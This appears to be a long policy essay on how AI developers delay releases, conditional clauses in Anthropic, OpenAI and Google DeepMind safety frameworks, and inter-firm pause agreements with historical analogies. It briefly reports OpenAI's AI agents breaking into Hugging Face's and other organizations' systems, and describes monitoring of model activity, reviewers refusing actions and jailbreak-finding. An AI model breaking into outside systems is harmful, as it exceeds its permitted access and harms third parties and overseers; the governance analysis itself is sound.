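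Mythos Preview does better on both counts. University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* describes how Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for a model it did not intend to release publicly. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model and found the same kind of danger, which provides an independent check that a developer's own report does not. The condition for release is the weak point, because Anthropic did not say how reliably its safeguards had to work and judged for itself when they were good enough.

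### LaMDA

Google's decision to hold back its chatbot is hard to judge because caution and timidity both predict much of what the company did. Lost advertising would have hurt only Google, while wrong answers would also have hurt users. TheWrap's *Why Google Ceded the Race to Debuting a Superior Chatbot*, written soon after ChatGPT's launch, pointed out that advertisements are difficult to fit into a conversation without annoying people. Google therefore had little reason to launch even an accurate chatbot until it had solved that problem.

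TheWrap argued that Google's reasons for keeping LaMDA private would weaken now that it had a competitor. OpenAI would take the early criticism, people would learn to be sceptical of chatbots, and Google might lose the market by waiting. More sceptical users might be misled less often, but the other two points concerned only Google's interests.

In the same article, former Google engineer Blake Lemoine predicted that if ChatGPT became a real threat, Google would "just bite the bullet and release LaMDA". Google announced Bard about two months later. A correct prediction is better evidence of timidity than an explanation given afterwards, but this was a single guess by someone Google had fired.

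The release of ChatGPT, which also made up answers, only partly justified a cautious Google in releasing its own chatbot. Google's search engine reached many people who had never tried ChatGPT, and withholding LaMDA still protected them. Google's 2018 principles also set no threshold that LaMDA could have failed in November and passed in February. The best evidence that Google had held back out of caution is that its executives had earlier objected to Meena on grounds of safety and fairness.

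Reputation was probably Google's stronger motive for waiting by the end. Google lost a great deal by waiting, but that does little to change this conclusion, because there is no good evidence that its leaders expected so large a loss when they chose to wait.

### Astra

OpenAI's delay of Astra looks more like caution. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the release was late by "a certain number of weeks because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that OpenAI then took extra time to make sure the launch was safe. The pause was a response to an accident that had already hurt another company and OpenAI's reputation. The extra time is better evidence of caution, because Astra had played no part in the accident.

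OpenAI named the relevant condition in its safety framework, first published in 2023 according to Axios, before anyone knew which model would meet it. But in August, OpenAI was rewriting the framework while applying it. It also decided for itself that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

OpenAI clearly used the time to reduce danger. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass suspicious cases to slower, more thorough monitors. OpenAI says it moved safety and alignment research to the newly secured systems before other work. In a later test, an automatic reviewer refused permission for an action, and Astra never tried to get around the refusal. But OpenAI concluded that the safeguards already on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, so some of the work after the accident gave internal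 research the kind of protection those products already had.

OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total, so the cost of its pause is uncertain. The company also had selfish reasons to pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff had recently left, and that Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought more researchers would have gone without a pause. A company indifferent to safety might have paused for a week or two to keep its employees and avoid a second accident before selling shares.

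OpenAI kept its largest training run on hold after Anthropic declined to slow down, which suggests that OpenAI was not simply copying its closest competitor. But Anthropic's refusal was not a model release, so nobody has yet shown what OpenAI would do if a rival released an equally dangerous model first.

Outsiders could verify only part of OpenAI's account when it announced that Astra would come out soon. OpenAI had designed the main alignment tests itself, promised the full results only at launch, and declined to name the companies that would get early access. It did not agree until November to have outside assessors embedded in the company (see "Agreements between competing developers"). On this evidence, concern about harm to others probably explains most of the extra time spent on Astra, while the earlier training pause could have come from either motive.

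### Objections to judging by motive

A company may not have a single main motive. An engineer may worry about users, a lawyer about lawsuits and an executive about the share price, and all of them may vote to wait. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models a private laboratory as maximizing π − χJ, where π is its profit, J is the harm its release policy leads to, and χ is the share of that harm it treats as its own loss. A company could have a high χ because its leaders are conscientious or because courts would make it pay, and its decisions would look the same either way, at least until the law changed.

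Knowing that a lab sincerely believes its safety justifications does not solve the problem either. Stratechery argues that Anthropic does believe its own, and that those beliefs keep leading to policies that are good for its business. For example, when Anthropic released Fable 5, it began keeping all users' data for 30 days and explained that this would help it catch people bypassing its safeguards. It said it would not train on the data, but Stratechery suspects that it eventually will. Staff who believe their company is the safest one have a reason to see almost anything that helps it as a safety measure.

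Rosenstock warns against equating what a signal means with what its sender intends, partly because doubting the signal then amounts to accusing the sender of bad faith. Outsiders can avoid this by asking how a firm is likely to behave under pressure, which rivals and governments need to know anyway. For example, a company that waits because it fears lawsuits may be quite dependable while the law stays in force.

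Hindsight makes motives look clearer than they were. People who call GPT-2's delay absurd know that the model did little damage, and people who call Google timid know that ChatGPT succeeded, but neither company knew the outcome when it decided. Documents from the time are the best way to correct for hindsight, but they often appear too late to be useful. For example, a historian published AT&T's reasons for holding back the answering machine nearly sixty years after the first prototype.

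The test about following a rival can be unfair to a cautious firm, because once a substitute is available, waiting may protect nobody and only deprive customers. In Commey's model, whether waiting still protects anyone depends on who already has the substitute. With the paper's baseline rates, which are assumptions, 39% of sophisticated attackers and 50% of ordinary defenders would still lack one after a year. A release helps only those who lack a substitute, so if the technology were equally useful to both groups, releasing it then would help the defenders more. But casual criminals with no other way to get the technology would gain almost its full power.

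A firm deciding whether to release a technology after a rival has done so should therefore be able to say whom its own release would help that the rival's does not. OpenAI could have argued that anyone determined to misuse GPT-2 already had the copy made by students. A company adding voice cloning to a product with a billion users would find that argument harder to make.

Finally, a selfish delay can protect people just as well as a principled one. In Commey's model, giving defenders early access creates a useful head start only if they deploy their protection before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ, and the public release comes after a time τ, the probability of this is:

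[μ/(μ + λ)] × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

If defenders take two months on average, attackers take six, and the firm waits three months, the chance of a useful head start is about 65%. If defenders also take six months on average, the chance falls to 32%. The formula does not include the firm's motive, so a company that restricted a model only because it was short of computing power could do more good than a conscientious one whose partners were slow to install patches.

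After OpenAI's August pause, Helen Toner argued that pacing means AI laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to. For the people a delay is supposed to protect, this is a better test than the firm's sincerity. But it is hard to apply in advance, because a timid firm that plans a three-month delay may end it when a rival launches in the second week.

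## Safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A developer can decide in advance, in writing, whether it will stop holding back once a rival launches. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, almost regardless of what competitors did. In February 2026 it replaced much of that promise with commitments that apply only if rivals show similar restraint or the company is clearly ahead of them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also made parts of their safety frameworks depend on what other developers do. Such clauses can help careful companies keep to a common standard, but they can also allow all of them to abandon it.

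### The 2023 promise and its exceptions

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the policy required a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

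Even this version said Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic would first consult governments, and it would explain its decision publicly as far as possible. A product launch by an ordinary competitor would not have come close to meeting this condition.

A footnote in version 2.0, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably. Anthropic might now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. The reasoning was that Anthropic's models would then add little to the existing danger. If it did lower its requirements, it would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

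The promise still applied until a rival did this, and it had some effect. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers against chemical and biological weapons, which it needed for ASL-3. It switched those safeguards on in May 2025 without waiting for anyone else, and later described the cost as reasonable.

### The rewrite of February 2026

On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this system. The main justification was a collective action problem. Anthropic argued that society should care about the total risk from all developers, and that if one developer paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

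In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that were more specific: its tests could not clearly show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had moved slowly, and a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest safety levels. For example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had also given ambiguous results, and stronger models came out before such studies finished.

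Only some of these problems concern competition. A developer with no rivals would still struggle with ambiguous tests and with the strictest standard for protecting model weights, which the research organization RAND considers "currently not possible" to meet and likely to require help from national security agencies. A company could respond to such problems by promising to wait until it had better tests or more help. They become a reason not to make that promise only when combined with the collective-action argument.

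The new version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The gap between the two varies with the danger. For models that could help people with basic scientific training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and expects to meet its own industry-wide recommendation. It makes no such prediction for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research, where it recommends that every frontier developer make a strong argument that even top-tier states could not steal a model and cause a catastrophe with it. Anthropic's own plan there sets out work to do rather than a level of safety to reach. The company plans to carry out ambitious security research, keep central records of all critical development work, and have AI check those records for suspicious behaviour.

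Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, one goal led Anthropic to build an automated way of finding jailbreaks that it judged to be at least as good as all the participants in its public bug-hunting programme. It had done this by October 6, nearly three months ahead of schedule. But Anthropic picks goals that it thinks it can achieve, so meeting them is little evidence of what it would do if safety required a long delay.

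Anthropic no longer makes a general promise to pause. In an April 2026 clarification, it stressed that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Every company already has that freedom, so rivals and governments cannot rely on Anthropic to pause.

### What Anthropic still promises

Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on December 2, 2026. It keeps three commitments related to competitors in an appendix. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

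| Scenario | Evidence required | Anthropic's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has a highly capable model or will imminently develop one, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed until it can, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay as needed until it does |
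| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment applies when waiting would hurt Anthropic least and protect the public longest. But the duty to wait begins only when Anthropic has clear evidence, and it ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has the lead. Waiting also shrinks that lead. If Anthropic were six months ahead and its rivals kept working, the commitment could delay it by about six months at most, even if the safeguards took a year.

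The second commitment resembles the stag hunt, in which a firm waits if its rivals do. Its condition is hard to meet because it covers "every" competitor near the threshold, so a single careless one releases Anthropic from the duty. The third commitment can apply at any time, but it cannot force a delay.

None of the three requires a delay when several companies are close together and at least one is careless or hard to assess. This is probably the most likely situation, and the one in which companies have the strongest incentive to cut corners. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

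Anthropic has accepted some procedural limits in those cases. If it decides that the industry's overall risk is high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose the same danger anyway, it must explain that comparison in a public risk report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to keep the company to its public mission, must all approve the report. But the trust may be a weak check. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing for its share sale, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

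### The threshold Anthropic met in November

A real case soon tested the policy. Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because AI is doing the research. Twice the rate means two years' progress in one, so if a normal year brought a ninefold increase in the effective scale of training, a year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold increase.

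On November 9, 2026, Anthropic said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold. The next day, it told investors that the company had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since the first was about a single model and the second about where the company's research was going.

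Neither statement probably created a duty to delay. The first commitment applies only if a highly capable model exists or is imminent. Anthropic had just told investors what it expected from future models, and that would meet the threshold, so such a model was arguably imminent. The definition fits badly, though, because a fast rate of progress isn't a property of any one model. Anthropic would also need clear evidence that no competitor was close, but OpenAI had matched Mythos Preview within 16 days in April, and nothing made public in November pointed to a much longer lead.

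The second commitment would require strong evidence that every competitor near the threshold had catastrophic risk under control. That would be hard to show for OpenAI, which had paused training in August and September after its AI agents got into other organizations' computer systems. The third might have applied if, for example, Anthropic had strong evidence that OpenAI's new automated monitoring was significantly better than its own and no more expensive to run. Anthropic would then have had to make a significant effort, but it would not have had to delay.

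Crossing the threshold did have other consequences. Anthropic must get an outside review of any risk report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out information readers need to judge the risk. Its plans for security research, record-keeping and tests of its models' behaviour also apply at this threshold. Anthropic said it was still assessing the implications.

The old policy, version 2.2, would have been stricter in principle because it required stronger safeguards for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress before Anthropic could continue. It is unclear whether that policy would have required a pause on November 10. In its filing that day, Anthropic dropped an earlier statement that no current model exceeded the threshold, but it based the new finding on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what current models had done.

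### The delay that Anthropic chose

Anthropic then announced a small delay that its policy did not appear to require. Its chief executive wrote on November 30 that developers should slow AI development, but that stopping it was neither feasible nor desirable (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research aimed at improving future models. This wait may grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh 2026, *AI*).

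The 14-day rule is a rare public example of a developer limiting its own internal use of a model. It should be only a small burden, because Anthropic's existing models can keep helping with research during the wait. The wait is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Dario Amodei wants the law to require of everyone. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extremely powerful AI. The waits would then add up to only 84 days.

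The training delay is more substantial, three times as long as OpenAI's two-week pause in August. But large training runs often start late for ordinary reasons, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the delay would have happened anyway. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading after the announcement. Many things could have moved the price that morning, but the rise gives no sign that investors expected a large competitive penalty.

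These steps count slightly against the view that Anthropic will never slow down alone. Mowshowitz had read the October filing as saying that Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own but would pace itself only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic accepted a 14-day delay without an industry-wide agreement. But it described the delay as an experiment, so rivals cannot count on it to continue.

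### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's clauses

OpenAI added a provision about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. OpenAI may lower its requirements for a type of danger if another developer produces a system with "High" or "Critical" abilities of that type and lacks comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

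The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it would only slow one. Suppose three developers have safeguards that rate 10, 10 and 3 on some scale. The first two could each drop to 4 and still be more careful than the third. The judgment about overall risk is also easy to interpret loosely, because once a dangerous system is available elsewhere, a company can nearly always argue that its own system adds little risk. If the dangerous system's weights can be downloaded, companies could make this argument indefinitely, because nobody can recall them.

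OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August 2026, after the Hugging Face incident. The new version could improve the clause by stating what evidence counts as rigorous confirmation and setting a minimum that OpenAI would keep whatever its rivals did. The old framework contributed to restraint that month, when OpenAI restricted work on Astra although no competitor had agreed to do the same (see "The restricted releases and pauses of 2026").

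Google DeepMind's clause is looser. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended its safeguards to the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant organizations provided similar protection. It said its own adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. It did not say how many others would have to do so, or what evidence it would need before deciding that they had not.

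### The argument over unilateral pauses

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the February rewrite in an interview with TIME. According to Semafor, he argued that unilateral commitments did not make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, argued in a personal capacity that people had taken the old policy to be more binding than it was. He noted that the company had always been able to revise it, and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. His account is fair to the 2024 footnote, but much less so to the 2023 emergency clause, which did not cover ordinary competition.

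In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a paper about AI systems that design their own successors. Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would be easier to arrange but would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. It supported a pause only if several well-funded laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions, Fortune (2026) reported. That same week, OpenAI instead wanted democratic governments to set the rules and said that no single laboratory should decide the pace of AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

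The argument against pausing while rivals continue is strongest for a company that is level with careless rivals and would have to stop for a long time. It is weaker for short delays. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for nine weeks with no visible loss of revenue, and OpenAI stopped much of its training for two weeks and still released Astra. Neither had to give up its business or its safety research. A company could promise to accept a limited delay, such as up to three months, even if it could not responsibly promise to wait indefinitely.

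A leader's pause may also slow its rivals, because they copy its methods and race to catch up. Dario Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field". A critic of Anthropic's strategy argues in Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the company draws other developers into a race for more powerful AI while trying to draw them into one for better safety. This does more harm than good if, as Mowshowitz believes, even Anthropic's safety standards fall far short of what is needed. The case for continuing also assumes that the company making it is more careful than its rivals. Every developer can believe that of itself, so all of them could continue for the same reason.

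The critics' other complaint is about trust. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which the old promise would have been hardest to keep. It presents this as honesty about what it could deliver, and openly changing a promise is certainly better than quietly breaking it. But a promise to pause was valuable mainly because it would apply when the company no longer wanted to pause. People who relied on the first promise now have less reason to rely on the next one.

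Some later changes fit this criticism, though not perfectly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz predicts that laboratories will adjust a threshold, or find another way round it, if a model crosses it without seeming dangerous. In July 2026 Anthropic narrowed its threshold for automated research. The new version excluded cases in which AI made progress much faster than it would otherwise have been but the overall rate was steady or falling. Anthropic said it wanted the threshold to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, which had proved hard to define. Four months later it announced that it had met the narrower threshold, which a company determined to avoid its own rules would have had little reason to do.

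Critics also worry that other developers will imitate the retreat. This is plausible because OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. Conditional clauses may have spread the same way, since Anthropic added one in a footnote in October 2024, Google DeepMind in February 2025 and OpenAI in April. But the three companies faced the same competition and could have reached the idea separately. There is no clear case yet of a rival weakening its policy because of the 2026 rewrite.

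### Who has to prove what

The most important difference between these clauses is what happens when a company cannot tell how careful its rivals are. OpenAI keeps its safeguards unless it confirms that a rival has fallen short, while Anthropic has to match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence that they are all careful.

Suppose a developer has two rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of being careful. One kind of promise binds the developer only if it can prove that both rivals are careful. The other kind binds the developer unless it can prove that at least one rival is careless. The table uses invented numbers to show how often each promise would bind, depending on the chance of getting clear evidence about each rival.

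| Chance of clear evidence about each rival | Binds only if both are proven careful | Binds unless one is proven careless |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 64% |
| 50% | 16% | 81% |
| 0% | 0% | 100% |

With perfect information, the two promises are equivalent. When evidence is available only half the time, the first binds in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.5 for each rival, squared) and the second in 81%. In 48% of all cases, both rivals are careful but the first promise does not bind the developer. In 17% of all cases, the second promise binds the developer even though a rival is careless. A company that fears falling behind will prefer the first error, while the public will often prefer the second.

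The first kind of promise also gets weaker as the number of rivals grows. With four rivals instead of two, it would bind in 41% of cases with perfect information, and in less than 3% if evidence were available half the time. It can also fail when two companies each promise to be careful once the other has proved that it is, since both can keep their promises even if neither starts.

Conditional promises can still support cooperation, but only if companies can see what their rivals do. Fast detection supports waiting in the repeated game for the same reason (see "Why competition makes a delay costly, and how costly"). Anthropic's threshold concerns the speed of internal research, which is much harder to observe than a release. Anthropic admits in the appendix that it will often lack the information to know whether a scenario applies.

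Anthropic's own disclosures illustrate the problem. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), evaluators who had seen the private version thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by July 15. Zinner adds that, by METR's calculation, the private report's figures implied progress at 1.97 times the normal rate, just below the factor of two that the threshold requires. Zinner also notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed. Three months later, for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster.

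That is a legitimate reason for secrecy, but a competitor deciding whether to match Anthropic's restraint would want to see much of the same evidence. An outside evaluator can report a conclusion without publishing the details behind it, but this helps only if the conclusion is fairly clear and rivals trust it. In this case, even researchers with access to the private data were unsure which side of the line Anthropic was on.

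## Agreements between competing developers

Under a conditional promise, each company must judge its rivals on its own, usually without the evidence it needs. In an agreement, the companies decide together when everyone must wait and who checks that they do. Scientists and industries have made such agreements before, with very uneven results. AI developers spent much of 2026 asking the US government to help them make one, partly because competition law may forbid the most binding kind.

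### What an agreement has to do

An agreement to wait needs a shared condition for when every firm must stop. If each firm applies its own test, one may stop while another carries on in good faith with an equally dangerous model. The firms should therefore measure the condition the same way, for instance by a score on a common test, and agree on an equally clear condition for starting again.

Breaches also have to be detected quickly. Outsiders can't see training or internal use, so detecting breaches there would require inspectors, records or some way of monitoring computing power.

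Breaking the agreement must then cost more than it gains. Suppose a firm gains G by breaking its word, the others catch it with probability p, and it loses F when they do. A firm that cares only about profit will comply if:

pF > G

If breaking the agreement and launching early would earn a firm an extra $300 million, and the other firms always discovered a breach, a loss of slightly more than $300 million would deter it. If they discovered only 30% of breaches, the loss would have to exceed $1 billion. Fines, higher insurance premiums, staff departures and rivals' decisions to stop waiting too would all count toward that loss.

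### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974, eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried most about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about inserting DNA from animal viruses. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments. The next year, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, made such precautions a condition of its grants.

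The pause lasted seven months, and no breach has come to light. A biologist could easily tell whether a planned experiment was on the list. Few laboratories could do the work, and a scientist who cheated would have gained little without publishing the result, which would have exposed the breach. Nobody was selling anything yet, so laboratories also lost little by waiting.

Competition made compliance harder. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing other groups to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier. Writing in Nature in 2008, Berg thought a similar agreement would be harder to reach now that many scientists work for companies.

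### The nuclear industry's inspectors

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Every company that runs a nuclear power plant in the United States belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies visit each plant about every two years, watch people work and grade its performance. INPO keeps the grades from the public but presents them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. The industry's mutual insurer requires its members to belong to INPO and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

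In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees explains that competitors accepted this because they believed another serious accident at any plant could close all of them. He also describes the pressure they could apply. In 1987, the federal regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators slept on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the company's management had failed, and the top executives soon left.

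American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO was not solely responsible, because the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and competition in electricity markets later gave owners more reason to run their plants well. INPO's visits also failed to catch damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid.

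### The chemical industry's codes

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association required every member to adopt codes of practice on pollution, safety and communication with neighbours. For more than a decade, though, members mostly reported on their own progress, and the association did not expel companies for falling short.

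King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, between 1987 and 1996. Members improved no faster than other chemical companies, and some tests suggested they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from the programme's reputation.

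Two later studies by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, both from 2013, complicate this result. One found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%, while the other found that it cut accidents by about two-thirds. The effects possibly differ because an explosion can destroy the company's own plant, whereas ordinary emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If so, the programme helped members do what was already in their interest but did little to reduce harm to others.

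### Why the results differed

| | Recombinant DNA pause | INPO | Responsible Care before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members had to do | Postpone listed experiments | Meet detailed operating standards | Follow broad codes of practice |
| Who checked | Other scientists, mainly through publication | Visiting teams of experts | Mostly the companies themselves |
| Cost of a breach | Reputation, and perhaps funding | Peer pressure, insurance costs and trouble with the regulator | Very little |
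| Result | No known breach in seven months | Much better performance over two decades | Emissions fell no faster than at other firms |

The programmes with outside checks and penalties for breaches did better. INPO's inspections would probably have achieved much less without an insurer that could raise premiums and a regulator that could close a plant. Most of INPO's standards also paid for themselves eventually, because a reactor that runs safely has fewer shutdowns and sells more electricity. An agreement between AI developers to delay would need heavier penalties to hold, because a developer that waits sells less.

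One AI company's safety failure harms the others only to some extent. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, politicians called for rules covering the whole industry, but customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could move to a competitor. As with face search, newcomers are also a problem, because they can ignore whatever the existing companies have agreed.

### Sharing information

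The Frontier Model Forum is the main standing body through which AI developers cooperate on safety. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities in their models, threats from people misusing them, and abilities that cause concern.

Sharing safety information doesn't require any company to delay a release, so a company gives up little by complying. It can also benefit directly, because a jailbreak that works on a rival's model may work on its own. According to the International Center for Law & Economics, members of the Frontier Model Forum have also used it to exchange information about distillation, in which a competitor trains a model on another model's outputs. They did this to protect their businesses at least as much as the public,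 but were still unsure how much the law let them share.

Cooperation has gone less far on unreleased models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems, but only models already released. Joint tests before release would be far more useful for deciding whether to delay it. The International Center for Law & Economics repeats a suggestion from the legal site Lawfare that antitrust concerns may prevent companies from testing each other's unreleased models. Fear of exposing trade secrets could explain equally well why the companies tested only released ones.

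Just Security, another legal site, reports that employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for the lack of collaboration. This is hard to check because they say it in off-the-record meetings, and it would also be a convenient excuse for a company that doesn't want to share.

### Pausing when a model fails a test

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) is the most detailed proposal for competing developers to pause work together. Under this proposal, developers test their models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the others, who pause work on similar models. The developers then investigate and reduce the danger, and resume work once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

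Coordinated pausing would fix one problem with acting alone. In Ding's model of safety warnings, a lab that announces a dangerous ability may spur its rivals to work faster, but if the labs had agreed to pause together, the same announcement would make them stop.

The scheme depends heavily on the test. Anthropic's experience with ambiguous results suggests that developers would often disagree about whether a model had failed. They would also have to decide which other models were similar enough to pause, and a company close to a launch would have a strong incentive to say that its own was not. Testing could also become a competitive tool. A company slightly behind might welcome a failed test that stopped the leader, while the leader might delay testing as long as the rules allowed.

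*Coordinated Pausing* cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought that developers should pause if they detect sufficiently dangerous abilities. But agreeing in a survey doesn't commit anyone to pausing. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked laboratories to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no laboratory paused (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*).

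Developers could coordinate a pause in several ways. Each could decide for itself whether to pause, under public pressure. They could sign an agreement with one another, or each could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would run the tests and order the pauses. A law could also require the tests and pauses. The looser arrangements are easier to set up but give developers less reason to trust that their rivals have stopped.

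### Promises that take effect together

In June 2026, Anthropic said it would pause if its rivals verifiably did. A company in that position could sign a promise that binds nobody until enough rivals have signed too. This suits a stag hunt well because it removes the danger of pausing alone. Everyone also starts on the same day, so companies don't get stuck waiting for each other to go first. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, took effect only after at least 11 parties that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption had joined.

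It is difficult to choose how many developers must sign before an agreement takes effect. Suppose each of five developers has an independent 90% chance of signing. If all five must sign, the agreement has a 59% chance of taking effect. If four are enough, the chance rises to 92%, but one company can then stay out and take the others' customers, which gives every developer a reason not to sign.

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that did not join, which discouraged them from staying out. AI developers could try something similar, perhaps by asking cloud providers not to serve companies that refuse to sign their agreement. But competitors may break competition law simply by organizing a boycott of another firm.

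In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI wrote that the specifics would vary from case to case, but that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the other project succeeding within two years.

The race model by Armstrong and colleagues supports the idea behind this pledge, because a team in the model that is equally happy to see a careful rival win has no reason to cut corners. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and nobody could penalize it for deciding that no rival qualified. OpenAI has not publicly invoked the pledge, even though it and its main competitors now all say that AI may soon automate AI research. It also has many investors to answer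 to, which would make the pledge much harder to honour than in 2018.

### Outside assessors in the laboratories

Any of these arrangements would work better if an outsider could observe the companies' internal work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff members access similar to that of employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

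OpenAI followed a month later. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), it reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its findings independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

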